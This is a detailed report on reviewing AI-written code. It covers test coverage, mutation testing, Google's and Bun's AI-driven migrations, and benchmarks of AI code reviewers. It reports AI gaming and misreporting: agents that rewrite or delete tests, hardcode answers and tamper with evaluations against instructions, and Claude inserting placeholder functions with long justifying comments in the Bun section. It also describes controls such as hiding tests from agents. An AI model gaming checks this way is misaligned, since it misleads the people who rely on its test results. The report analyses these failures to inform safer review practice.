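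Authors who saw their ARCTIC drift score reduced it in the next version by 5.76 points more than authors who didn't see it. The results imply drops of about 15 and 9 points respectively. This is weak evidence that the display helps, because authors chose whether to use the new interface, and a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 20. The study also measured success by ARCTIC's own score, and a lower score doesn't necessarily mean fewer faults.

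### Highlighting the passages to read

Spotlight, the part of ARCTIC that picks out passages, was a response to Meta's existing AI reviewer. About 31% of that reviewer's comments concerned best practices and only 2% concerned security, compared with 7% and 19% of human comments. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the human sample included only comments that had led to a code change, while the AI sample also included comments that code authors had ignored. Among the AI comments that they acted on, 20% concerned security.

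Spotlight uses one model to propose passages to highlight and another to reject those that look wrong or unimportant. Maddila and colleagues tested Spotlight on 208 changes in which human reviewers had found a real problem and 90 whose earlier problems had been fixed.

| | Existing AI reviewer | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with a known problem that the tool flagged | 24% | 58% |
| Changes without a known problem that the tool flagged | 5% | 38% |
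| Changes in which one of its top five findings was at the known problem | 3% | 10% |

The second row, which follows from the paper's overall accuracy figures, makes Spotlight look less impressive because it flagged many more of the problem changes but also many more of the other changes. Its advantage is clearer in locating problems, which it did at about three times the existing tool's rate. Even so, a reviewer who read only its top five passages would have missed the known problem in about nine of ten problem changes. Some of the other passages may have contained real faults that the original reviewers missed, so Spotlight could be somewhat better than these figures suggest.

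Meta also uses the system to decide which changes can skip a colleague's review before merging. If drift is low and Spotlight highlights nothing, the author can confirm that the change is correct and merge it. But Spotlight highlighted nothing in 42% of the changes with known problems. The drift score would have to catch those, and it isn't designed to find faults in code that does what was requested.

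The early results don't show whether self-review is safe. Maddila and colleagues report that nobody had traced a defect to a self-reviewed change, but developers reverted 0.33% of these changes, compared with 0.17% of ordinary ones. Neither result is strong evidence without the number of self-reviewed changes, because a rate of 0.33% could be a single revert among about 300 changes.

### Letting reviewers search first

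Tufano and colleagues recommend showing AI comments only after the reviewer has finished reviewing without them. Using the averages from their experiment, a reviewer who found 50% of the planted problems alone and then added the 42% that GPT-4 found would end up with between 50% and 92%, depending on how much their findings overlapped. The total can't be lower than it would be without AI comments, as long as the reviewer searches just as hard when expecting them.

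Older evidence supports searching alone first. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research on formal inspections in which people found most faults while preparing by themselves, before the meeting.

The tool would have to enforce the order. The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study were told to examine the films before looking at the computer's marks, and they still did worse on the cancers it had missed. A review tool could hide its comments until the reviewer submits findings or reports none. That takes more time, because the reviewer may spend ten minutes working out a fault that the AI had already explained. It also delays useful reminders, so the reviewer should get a chance to search again after seeing the comments. For a busy team, hiding the comments at first makes most sense on the riskiest changes.

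Tools could also mark uncertain points. A general warning probably isn't enough, since Skitka's students knew that their aid made mistakes and still followed most of its wrong advice. A specific note, for example that the ticket is missing a time zone, gives the reviewer something to check. But anything without a note may then look safer than it is, as the unmarked films did. None of these experiments tested such notes.

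### The order of the files

Even without AI, the order in which a review tool lists files affects where reviewers direct their attention. GitHub and many other tools list them alphabetically. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, analysed 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects to investigate whether this order affects what reviewers find. Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) calculates from their data that each file gets about 16% fewer comments than the one before. At that rate, the tenth file gets about a fifth as many as the first.

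Later files might have fewer problems, so Fregnan and colleagues also ran an experiment. They asked 106 people, most of them practitioners, to review two files with a planted fault in each, and varied which file came first. People were more likely to find the fault in the file they saw first. However, Spadini and colleagues cite an experiment in which Baum and others found no substantial evidence that the order of a change's parts affects how well people review it.

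A tool could put the files that most need attention at the top. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) compared alphabetical, random and edit-based orders by how well each placed the files that needed the most reviewing near the top. Past comments don't reliably show which files needed the most reviewing, because reviewers saw the files in alphabetical order and may have commented more on the early ones just because they came first.

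If reviewers read the files in different orders, nobody has to predict which files matter. Suppose two people review a ten-file change, and each leaves an average of one comment on the first file they read and about 0.2 on the last. If both read in alphabetical order, the first file gets two comments and the last gets about 0.4. If one reads in reverse, every file gets between about 0.9 and 1.2. Varying the order spreads the reviewers' attention more evenly without increasing it, so it works best when nobody knows where the fault is likely to be.

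## What passing tests and migration reports can and cannot show

A reviewer who can't read a whole change often relies on its test results. A passing test shows that the code gave an acceptable answer for the inputs tested, but the code may still fail on others. This limit matters most in a bulk conversion, where an agent rewrites code in thousands of places and people may look at little besides a report of passes and failures.

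### What a passing test establishes

An automated test checks the code's results with assertions, statements that must be true for the test to pass. In the subscription example, a test might create a subscription that ends next week and assert that the customer can log in. That test would pass despite the original fault, which affects only the last day of a subscription.

Teams often judge their tests by coverage, the share of the code's lines that run during testing. The next-week test runs the faulty line, so the line counts as covered. A test with no assertions would cover it too, and would fail only if the program crashed. Low coverage is a useful warning, since tests rarely reveal a fault in a line they never run, but high coverage is much weaker evidence that the code is right.

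Mutation score measures whether the tests fail when the code is wrong. A tool inserts small faults one at a time, using the same kind of mutation operators that researchers use to plant faults for reviewers, and runs the tests after each one:

mutation score = inserted faults that make a test fail / all inserted faults

If the tool inserts 200 faults and the tests fail for 150 of them, the score is 75%. One of the 200 faults might change the corrected subscription check from "less than or equal to" back to "less than". The next-week test would still pass, but a test for a subscription that ends today would fail.

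Mutation testing is slow for a large program, because each inserted fault requires another run of the relevant tests. Some edits also leave behaviour unchanged, so no test could detect them, and they lower the score unless the team removes them. A more serious problem is that the inserted faults are small and mechanical, so tests may catch a different share of the faults that agents make, especially omissions. Mutation tools alter existing lines, so they won't reveal that code is missing, such as the handling of customers in Auckland.

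### Running the old and new versions side by side

Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and reports any differences. It suits bulk conversions because the new code should usually do exactly what the old code did, so the old version's results can serve as the expected answers. A team can generate millions of random inputs, or replay requests from real users, without working out the right answers by hand as it would to write assertions.

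When the old and new versions of a program behave differently, someone still has to decide which is right. Prisma, which makes database software, describes a case in which the difference was an improvement. AI agents had converted Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, to another programming language. On the old version, a test script's memory use kept growing and passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds, while on the new version the same script peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds.

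Two versions can also give the same wrong result. If a team converted the subscription service before anyone fixed the time zone, the new version would lock out customers in Auckland at the same wrong hour as the old one, and the comparison would find no difference. The method is also harder to use when a program acts on the outside world, because running both versions could repeat the action, such as charging every customer twice.

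### A migration report with 48 hidden faults

Suppose an agent converted the 10,000 places in a migration report and got 200 of them (2%) wrong. Tests cover 9,500 of the places. If the mistakes are spread evenly, 190 of them are in covered places. Tests that catch 80% of those will produce 152 failures.

| Category in the report | Places | Wrong conversions among them |
|---|---|---|
| Failed a test | 152 | 152 |
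| Passed | 9,348 | 38 |
| Not covered by tests | 500 | 10 |

The report gives the number of places in each category but can't give the number that are wrong. A reviewer who opens only the failures will never see 48 of the 200 wrong conversions, or nearly a quarter. In general:

hidden faults = N × w × (1 − c × s)

Here N is the number of converted places, w is the share that are wrong, c is the share that tests cover, and s is the share of wrong conversions in covered places that the tests catch. In the example, the number of hidden faults is 10,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.8) = 48. Covering every place would reduce this only to 40. Raising s to 95% instead would reduce it to about 20. A team that already has high coverage may therefore gain more from stricter assertions than from covering the remaining places.

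Most of the hidden faults are in conversions that passed their tests, but untested conversions are more likely to be wrong, at about one in 50 compared with one in 250. A reviewer with time to read 500 more conversions would come across about ten wrong ones by reading untested conversions, and about two by choosing at random from those that passed.

Failures can also lead a reviewer to hidden faults. If a test fails because the agent mishandled a date, the agent may have made the same mistake wherever else the program uses dates. The reviewer can search for those places, including those whose tests passed.

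That clue disappears if agents repair the failures before a person sees the report. Once they have fixed all 152 failures, the report lists 9,500 passes, 500 untested places and no failures. It looks much better than the earlier report, but the same 48 faults may still be there. Someone reviewing by exception would have at most the untested places to check.

### Google's 39 migrations

Google ran a large set of conversions in which people still read every change. Its advertising business used 32-bit integers to identify things such as customers and campaigns. These integers can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and Google was going to run out. Converting one such identifier to 64 bits by hand had taken around two years. Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, describe 39 later migrations that three developers carried out over twelve months with a language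 model. Each worked roughly as follows:

1. A search tool finds the places that use the identifier, then the places that refer to those, up to five steps away.
2. Software sorts them into places that need changing, places that don't, and places a developer has to examine.
3. The model rewrites each file, making three attempts.
4. Automated checks reject a rewritten file if, for example, only the spacing changed, the program no longer builds or a test fails.
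5. A developer inspects every change, corrects it if necessary and sends it to the owners of the code for approval.

The search can miss a place more than five steps away, and a migration report can't list a place the tool never found, even as untested. Ziftci and colleagues relied on the code owners' tests to expose such gaps. For the two most widespread identifiers, Google also released the changes slowly and watched for problems.

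Leaving out a necessary edit does not always cause an error. In an example from the paper, a toy shop's program reads the first bit of each toy's number to tell when the toy was produced. When the numbers change from 32 to 64 bits, that bit moves from position 31 to position 63. Code that still reads position 31 builds without errors.

Many existing tests couldn't have detected a missed conversion because they used small numbers. The number 5 fits in either format, so a test that uses it passes with or without the conversion. Google therefore instructed the model to replace the test values with numbers above 10 billion, which makes the tests stricter without changing their coverage.

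*How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) reports on 595 changes that Google merged, 74% of them generated by a model. People revised just over half of the AI-generated changes, even though the model's files had already passed the automated checks. Some of these revisions may have finished work that the model couldn't do, so they don't show that half the changes were faulty. But in most cases, people had to undo at least some of the model's edits because they were incorrect or unnecessary. Reviewers who looked only at failed tests would have left those edits in.

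The developers estimated that the system halved the total time a migration took. They did not time the work, and they had helped develop the system by giving feedback on it, so the estimate could overstate the time saved.

Ziftci and colleagues measured how much of the code the model wrote, but not how many faults reviewers caught or missed after the tests had passed, or whether the converted code became harder to maintain. Nikolov and colleagues say that manual review currently assures quality, and that any long-term effect on quality "remains to be seen". The results are good evidence that AI can write most of the code in a migration. They can't show what would happen if people stopped reviewing changes that pass the tests, because 306 reviewers from 149 teams took part in approving the changes.

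### Bun's conversion in 11 days

Bun's creator converted a whole program with far less human reading. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving 535,496 lines of code from Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude. Zig leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and Bun kept crashing and leaking memory. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems. Sumner says the AI use cost about $165,000 and estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is a company's account of its own product.

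At 200 lines an hour, reading the original code alone would take about 2,675 hours. Eleven days is 264 hours, so a person reading day and night at that pace would have covered only about a tenth of it.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide, which Sumner read and tried on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two AI reviewers then checked each piece of code. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the agents fixed. Finally, Bun's entire test suite had to pass on every platform Bun supports. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million assertions.

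The test suite suited the job unusually well. It was written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests worked unchanged on both the Zig and Rust versions. Sumner also confirmed that the tests were actually running, and reports that the agents didn't skip or delete any.

People read some of the code. Sumner compared "a lot of" the Rust with the original Zig side by side and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies. When agents made a mistake, Sumner changed their instructions instead of fixing the code by hand, so that the correction would apply wherever they were making the same mistake.

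### Faults that surfaced after the tests passed

Sumner merged the conversion in May 2026 with every test passing. By early July, Bun's team had fixed all 19 known regressions (faults that the old version didn't have). Sumner explains four of them. The last column of the table below lists a test that could have caught each one.

| What went wrong | Cause | Test that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
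| Live updates broke in some web projects | Rust leaves the contents of a debugging check out of released programs, while Zig keeps them | Updating such a project on a release build |
| Reading certain text crashed the program | The old code ignored a leftover byte, but the new code stopped with an error | Text with an odd number of bytes |
| Large projects hit a limit on stored filenames | A temporary value stayed in the code and cut the limit from 8.4 million to about 270,000 | A project with more than 270,000 stored filenames |
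| A stray "r" appeared after package names | The new code processed colour markers after inserting the name instead of before | Checking the exact text on the screen |

Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Someone comparing the two versions line by line could easily miss the difference without knowing both languages well. Differential testing with random text would soon have included text with an odd number of bytes, but it probably wouldn't have produced 270,000 filenames unless someone had thought to test very large projects.

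Nineteen regressions amount to about one for every 28,000 lines of the original, which is few for a conversion this fast. The new version also fixed 128 faults from the old one. But the 19 are only the regressions people had noticed before the first official Rust release in August. Two weeks later, the notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) listed fixes for at least eight more, including network requests that timed out too early. It is unclear from the notes whether the conversion caused these, and the August release contained many other changes.

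No test suite can prove some properties of code. Rust programmers mark code "unsafe" when the compiler can't fully check how it uses memory. A function without that mark is supposed to be safe however it is called. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI generated a week after the merge, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and flagged supposedly safe functions that were not safe. The tests had passed because they called these functions only in particular ways, which can't show that every possible call is safe.

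*What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an article in the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, says that repeating the project requires a motivated engineer who knows the code and a test suite so robust that "when the test suite passes, you know it works". Bun had the engineer and an exceptionally large test suite, but the tests still did not catch at least 19 regressions. The rewrite may be worthwhile despite these regressions for a program that was already crashing, but a bank converting its payment system would have less reason to accept them.

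### When the agent also writes the tests

People designed Bun's test suite around what Bun should do, long before the conversion. But in everyday work, an agent often writes the tests along with the code. It may base the expected results on what the code does now, so the tests record that instead of the intended behaviour.

In the subscription example, someone might ask an agent to add tests before anyone has noticed the fault. The agent could run the code, see that it refuses customers on their last paid day, and write a passing test that expects this refusal. If a developer later fixed the fault, the test would fail, and another agent might put the fault back to make the test pass.

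Neither coverage nor mutation score would show that this test is flawed. It runs the faulty line and fails if anyone changes the comparison, so it could raise both figures. Tests can have a high mutation score even when the code's behaviour is wrong, because the score measures only how well they detect changes in that behaviour.

Tests that record current behaviour are still useful in a conversion, as long as the agent writes them by running the old version. If it writes them from the converted code, it will record any conversion mistakes as correct behaviour.

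Agents also edit existing tests. In one of Ziftci and colleagues' examples, a test checked the database query that the program produced for a toy. The model changed both the toy's number and the expected query. Both changes were correct, but an agent could hide a fault with the same kind of paired edit, because the test would still pass. Reviewers should therefore read changes to expected answers even when every test passes. A conversion meant to preserve behaviour should need few such changes.

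### Agents that cheat to pass

An agent can also make tests pass by cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts it as cheating when a model reaches its goal through a shortcut the task was not meant to allow, whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone. StrongDM's agents rewrote tests to match faulty code. A coding agent might also delete a failing test, or write code that recognises the test's input and returns a stored answer, and the report would then show no failures.

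Sumner encountered a similar problem when Claude was instructed to get every part of Bun to compile. Claude replaced the functions that had errors with placeholders. The placeholders compiled, but tests that depended on the missing functions would have failed. Claude also wrote suspiciously long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

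The US standards agency NIST cites research in which some leading models cheated in most cases when tasks were impossible to complete honestly. More capable models generally cheated more. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* reports that, on a simple sorting task, agents often tampered with the evaluation even when their instructions explicitly prohibited it.

Both findings come from tasks that no agent could complete honestly, so they don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. The sorting experiment also tested older models, including Claude Opus 4. A team can't rely on test results to measure how often its own agents cheat, because the agents cheat to make the tests pass.

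### Tests that the agent can't control

The usual response is to restrict the agent's access to the tests that decide whether a change merges. If the agent can't edit them, it can't delete a test or change an expected answer. If it also can't read them, as with StrongDM's scenarios, it will find it harder to write code that works only on the test inputs. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *SDAD*, argue for a broader separation, in which the agents that write the code have no authority to release it. They propose this as a way of organising work but do not measure how many faults it prevents.

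Hiding the test files may not be enough. NIST describes agents that searched a project's saved history for information about its future code when they were supposed to be fixing faults on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark Monperrus cites. A team has to block this kind of access too, and decide how much to tell the agent about a failure. A detailed message helps the agent find the fault but also reveals what the hidden test checks.

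Someone other than the agent has to write these tests, which takes time, but a team can sometimes take them from another project. Bun is meant to behave like Node.js, an older program for running JavaScript. *Bun 1.4* (2026), the announcement of the first Rust release, reports that the team had added 1,517 tests from Node.js's test suite. These tests check for Node.js's behavior, so they can reveal faults that the old and new versions of Bun share, which a comparison between the two would miss.

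When an agent does write the tests, people can review them before they look at the code. Tests describe what the program should do in concrete cases. A reviewer who knows what the company promised its customers may notice that no test covers time zones, without working out how the program handles dates. Tests can also be much shorter than the code. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need one hour to read 200 lines of tests and ten hours to read the 2,000 lines of code submitted with them.

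*Test-Driven Code Review* (2019), an experiment by Spadini and colleagues with 93 developers, showed that those who read the tests first found more of the faults in the tests but noticed fewer maintainability problems in the code. Reading the tests first could still be worthwhile for an agent's change, because faulty code can keep passing a faulty test for as long as the team uses that test.

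## Whether AI reviewers catch what people and AI authors miss

The best AI reviewers now find well over half of the known faults in open-source changes, including many that human reviewers missed. But they approve many faulty changes that pass the tests, and two AI reviewers tend to miss the same faults. A person and an AI reviewer seem less likely to miss the same faults, though the evidence for this is indirect.

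### Scoring an AI reviewer

Researchers usually score an AI reviewer by its recall (its detection rate) and its precision (the share of its comments that identify real faults).

Suppose 100 changes contain 20 faults. An AI reviewer writes 60 comments, and 14 of them each identify a different fault. Its recall is 14/20, or 70%, and its precision is 14/60, or 23%. The other 46 comments are false alarms. If a developer needs five minutes to check each comment, the team spends five hours to find 14 faults. A second reviewer that writes 20 comments and finds 10 faults has a recall of 50%, but its comments take less than two hours to check. The first reviewer finds four more faults, and each takes about 50 more minutes of checking.

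AI reviewers designed to report every hidden issue can bury useful comments among spurious ones, according to *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents based on two models in March.

Some AI reviewers approve or reject a whole change instead. Their false alarm rate is the share of correct changes that they reject.

### Why past comments set a ceiling

Calculating recall requires a list of the faults in the code. Many benchmarks take that list from people's comments on past changes. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) turned such comments into automated tests. An AI reviewer comments on the original change, a coding agent revises the code in response, and the reviewer succeeds if the revised code passes the test. In March 2026, PR-Agent, Devin Review, Claude Code and Codex together solved about 40% of the tasks.

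This shows how often AI reviewers repeat what people found, but not how often they find problems people missed. If no human reviewer had asked about time zones in the subscription fix, an AI reviewer that did would get no credit. The tests can also require the specific fix the human reviewer wanted. In one task, the reviewer wanted to replace a database field that had a length limit. Claude Code flagged the same limit but suggested raising it, so it failed.

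The human record of a project's faults can be misleading because it can leave out many real ones. For *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had coding agents search 20 whole projects and compared their findings with 2,457 faults that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. With the main search method, at most 8.1% of any agent's findings matched one of those faults. Yet a panel of AI models judged 84% of a sample of the unmatched findings to be real faults, and a person who graded 180 findings mostly agreed with the panel. A benchmark that relied on the maintainers' record would have counted these real faults as false alarms. In *Active-SWE* (2026), too, the record lacked more than half of the valid faults that each of three agents found.

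### Which changes defeat AI reviewers

A fairer test includes faults that reviewers missed and people found later. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, each with a known fault. Reviewers had caught half of the faults before merging, and people had found the other half afterwards. Ten models reviewed the changes without being told that a fault existed. The table gives results for five of them. A fault counts as found if one of the model's top five comments identified it.

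| Model | Found, of faults reviewers had caught | Found, of faults reviewers had missed | Comments per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 64% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70% | 47% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 49% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 36% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 55% | 33% | 3.1 |

Opus 5 found 71.9% of the faults overall, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. Much of that gain comes from writing more comments. If only the top comment counts, Opus 5 found 42% and Opus 4.6 found 36%. Yang and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate, and one can't be calculated from their data, because a comment that doesn't match the known fault may still describe another real fault.

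Language models did most of the labelling. They filtered the list of faults, and a panel of three models decided whether each comment matched a fault. The researchers checked 40 of the faults by hand and accepted 37. They also judged 40 reviews themselves and agreed closely with the panel.

The AI reviewers had more difficulty with large changes and with changes that mixed several kinds of file. Their odds of finding a fault were about half as high in a change that fixed another fault as in one that added a feature, possibly because the model mainly checked whether the fix worked. The odds were 2.6 times as high if the fault was visible in the edits. The subscription fix is small, but it repairs a fault, and its time zone problem depends on facts outside the edits.

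Models also detected faults up to 25.5% less often in 800 changes from two very large codebases at one company than in the open-source projects. Only 23% of the faults in the company's changes were visible in the edits, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. This difference in visibility explains about a fifth of the gap in detection.

AI reviewers opened the file containing the fault in 96% of reviews but identified the fault in only 56%. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, all the models examined accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the change's description both stated what the code was supposed to do. An agent's confident summary can therefore mislead an AI reviewer as well as a person.

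*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure. The best systems it tested found about a third of the known faults in 174 changes to Python projects. It tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemini Code Assist, and the age of the models probably explains most of the difference. People had found all of these faults after the changes were merged. GPT-5 mini found 34% of them, almost the same as its 33% on that kind of fault in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. Gemini Code Assist found only 8%, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A team that judges an AI reviewer by how sensible its comments seem could therefore badly overestimate how many faults it catches.

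### Changes that look right but are wrong

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested AI reviewers on fixes that pass a project's ordinary tests but fail stricter ones. Three Claude models each reviewed the same 90 agent-written fixes to Django, a Python web framework. The models could run code and write their own tests. The researchers varied the effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers. By the final labels, 55 of the fixes were wrong and 35 were correct.

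| Model | Wrong fixes approved, low effort | Wrong fixes approved, high effort | Correct fixes rejected, high effort | Cost per review, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% | $0.12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% | $0.05 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% | $0.01 |

The researchers found that about 167 of every 1,000 agent-written Django fixes that pass the ordinary tests fail the stricter ones. At the rates in the table, Opus 5.5 at high effort would stop 91 of those and let 76 through. Although it would reject only about 48 of the 833 correct fixes (6%), roughly one in three of its rejections would be a false alarm.

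The labels are the weakest part of this study. A language model helped write the stricter tests, which sometimes check behaviour that nobody had asked for. After the reviews, language models and the three researchers rechecked every label and changed 11. An AI coder still judged that the original request didn't require the tested behaviour for 32 of the 55 "wrong" fixes, and that it clearly did for only six. Opus at high effort approved one of those six. The true miss rate could be well below 45%, but six fixes are too few to estimate it. Two of the researchers also have ties to Trust My Bot, a tool that has an AI reviewer check code before it is merged.

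Opus often noticed a fault and approved the fix anyway. At high effort, it described the tested fault for 36 of the 55 wrong fixes (65%) but approved 14 of those 36, according to the AI models that classified the reviews. Approval may have been reasonable where the request didn't cover the tested behaviour. But a team that merges changes on an AI reviewer's approval, as Meta does with some low-risk ones, would miss those warnings unless somebody read the comments.

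Familiar code didn't help Opus either. It could reproduce many of the official Django fixes from the text of the request alone, presumably because it had seen them in training. At high effort, it approved 57% of the wrong fixes when it could recall the whole official fix and 31% when it could recall only part. It may have approved wrong fixes because they resembled the one it remembered, but the issues whose fixes it recalled in full may also have been harder.

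### Why adoption doesn't measure correctness

Outside benchmarks, researchers often measure how many of a reviewer's suggestions developers adopt. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people.

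AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, but developers adopted similar numbers from each, about 14,600 from AI and 14,500 from people. Of the suggestions about faults, developers adopted about 5,500 from AI and about 330 from people. These counts understate what people contributed because they include only suggestions written as ready-to-apply code, which people use much less often than AI reviewers do.

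A developer can reject a correct suggestion or adopt a wrong one. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had discussed but not adopted:

| Reason for not adopting the suggestion | Share |
|---|---|
| It was incorrect or would break the code | 28.7% |
| The developer fixed the problem another way | 24.0% |
| It was unnecessary or already handled | 16.4% |
| The developer said the problem was fixed, but no matching edit exists | 11.2% |
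| The developer preferred a different approach | 10.2% |
| Deferred or unclear | 9.5% |

In nearly a quarter of these cases, the AI reviewer had apparently found a problem worth fixing but was not credited for it. Conversely, a hurried developer may accept a plausible suggestion without checking it. Developers also have a social reason to adopt a colleague's suggestion, since the colleague may otherwise refuse to approve the change.

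Speed is also a poor measure of review quality. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 1.02 million reviewed changes in 207 projects. Reviews that involved AI agents often reached a decision faster, but their quality was no better.

### When two reviewers miss the same fault

Requiring several agents to approve a change, as Monperrus proposed, helps less the more often they miss the same faults. If one checker misses a share p₁ of faults and another misses p₂, the share that both miss is:

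p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checkers' misses. It is 0 if a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely, and it rises as they miss more of the same faults.

Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of faults. If their misses are independent, 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%. Out of 100 faults, the first checker misses 30, and the second catches 21 of those if the misses are independent but only 10 or 11 if they are correlated.

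*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found, mainly using multiple-choice questions, that models make more similar mistakes when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. Adding a second accurate AI reviewer may therefore help less than its individual score suggests. Comparing the reviewers' answers won't necessarily expose their shared errors, because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, models that consistently make the same error don't contradict one another.

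Three studies give enough detail to estimate the correlation for pairs of reviewers. One of them, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), used 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Ten of the pieces were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts.

| Pair of reviewers | Faults | Both would miss if independent | Both missed | Correlation |
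|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 (Shen and colleagues) | 55 | 24% | 38% | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (Song) | 150 | 36% | 43% | 0.31 |
| Human reviewers and Claude Opus 5 (Yang and colleagues) | 1,000 | 14% | 18% | 0.17 |

As one would expect, the correlation is highest for two models from one developer and lowest for a person and a model. But the comparison is rough, because each pair reviewed different faults. The figure for the two Claude models is probably too high, since both may have been right to approve some of the disputed fixes. The figure for a person and a model leaves out faults that nobody ever noticed, and including them could raise or lower it.

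*PROBE* also suggests that models tend to miss the same faults. Among faults that maintainers later fixed, other models found 5% of the time those that none of nine GPT-5.6 Luna runs had found, and 87% of the time those that all nine had found. Agents reported many wrong calculations and comparisons, like the original fault in the subscription example, while maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle a kind of input it should have supported.

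### A second pass, a different model or a person

Asking a model to review its own work again in the same conversation is the weakest form of second check. In Song's experiment, Claude found 28% of the planted errors on its first review and 23% on its second. Yet self-review seems common. Zhong and colleagues' data include 928 conversations in which an AI reviewed an AI-written change, and in 94% of them the same agent wrote and reviewed the change.

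One review by Claude in a fresh conversation and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from using a different model. Song also used software to match findings to errors and did not check the matches by hand.

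Yang and colleagues tried several ways of adding to a single review by GPT-5.6 Sol. Some used three reviews, which another agent merged into one list.

| Arrangement | Found, of faults reviewers had caught | Found, of faults reviewers had missed | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 66% | 49% | $1.77 |
| A second agent revises the first review | 67% | 52% | $3.62 |
| Three reviews by the same model | 68% | 54% | $6.31 |
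| Three reviews by different models | 67% | 53% | $6.24 |
| One review, told to be comprehensive | 71% | 54% | $1.59 |

Using different models was no better than using the same one three times, though the merging step may have discarded some of what the different models found. A more demanding instruction did better than both at about a quarter of the cost, but it made almost no difference for Opus 5, which already wrote long reviews.

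A person probably adds more than any of these. Of the faults that reviewers caught before merging, Opus 5 missed 20% and a single review by GPT-5.6 Sol missed 34%. If the projects had relied on those models instead, the missed faults would have been merged unless a test caught them. People were also relatively better at finding maintainability problems, while the models were better at finding severe faults and reliability problems. However, the benchmark favours people because it includes only faults that a person eventually found.

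### People, AI and both on the same faults

Yang and colleagues report that people alone caught 50% of the faults, Opus 5 alone caught 72%, and the two together would catch 82%. The researchers chose half the faults from those that reviewers had caught, so the 50% doesn't measure how well people review. The 82% depends on the same choice, because it combines that half with the 64% of the other half that Opus 5 caught. It also assumes that people would search just as hard if they could see an AI reviewer's comments.

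Tufano and colleagues' experiment compared all three on the same planted problems. Developers found no larger share of the problems with GPT-4's comments than without them, but that model is long out of date.

The newer experiments with planted errors or wrong fixes, by Song and by Shen and colleagues, had no human reviewers. Researchers could give the same AI-written changes, with planted faults, to people, to a current AI reviewer, and to people who see the AI's comments only after doing their own review. They would need to count false alarms as well as the faults each group found. Finding many of the faults should require knowledge from outside the edits, because AI reviewers do worst on those faults and a person who knows the product may have the most to add.
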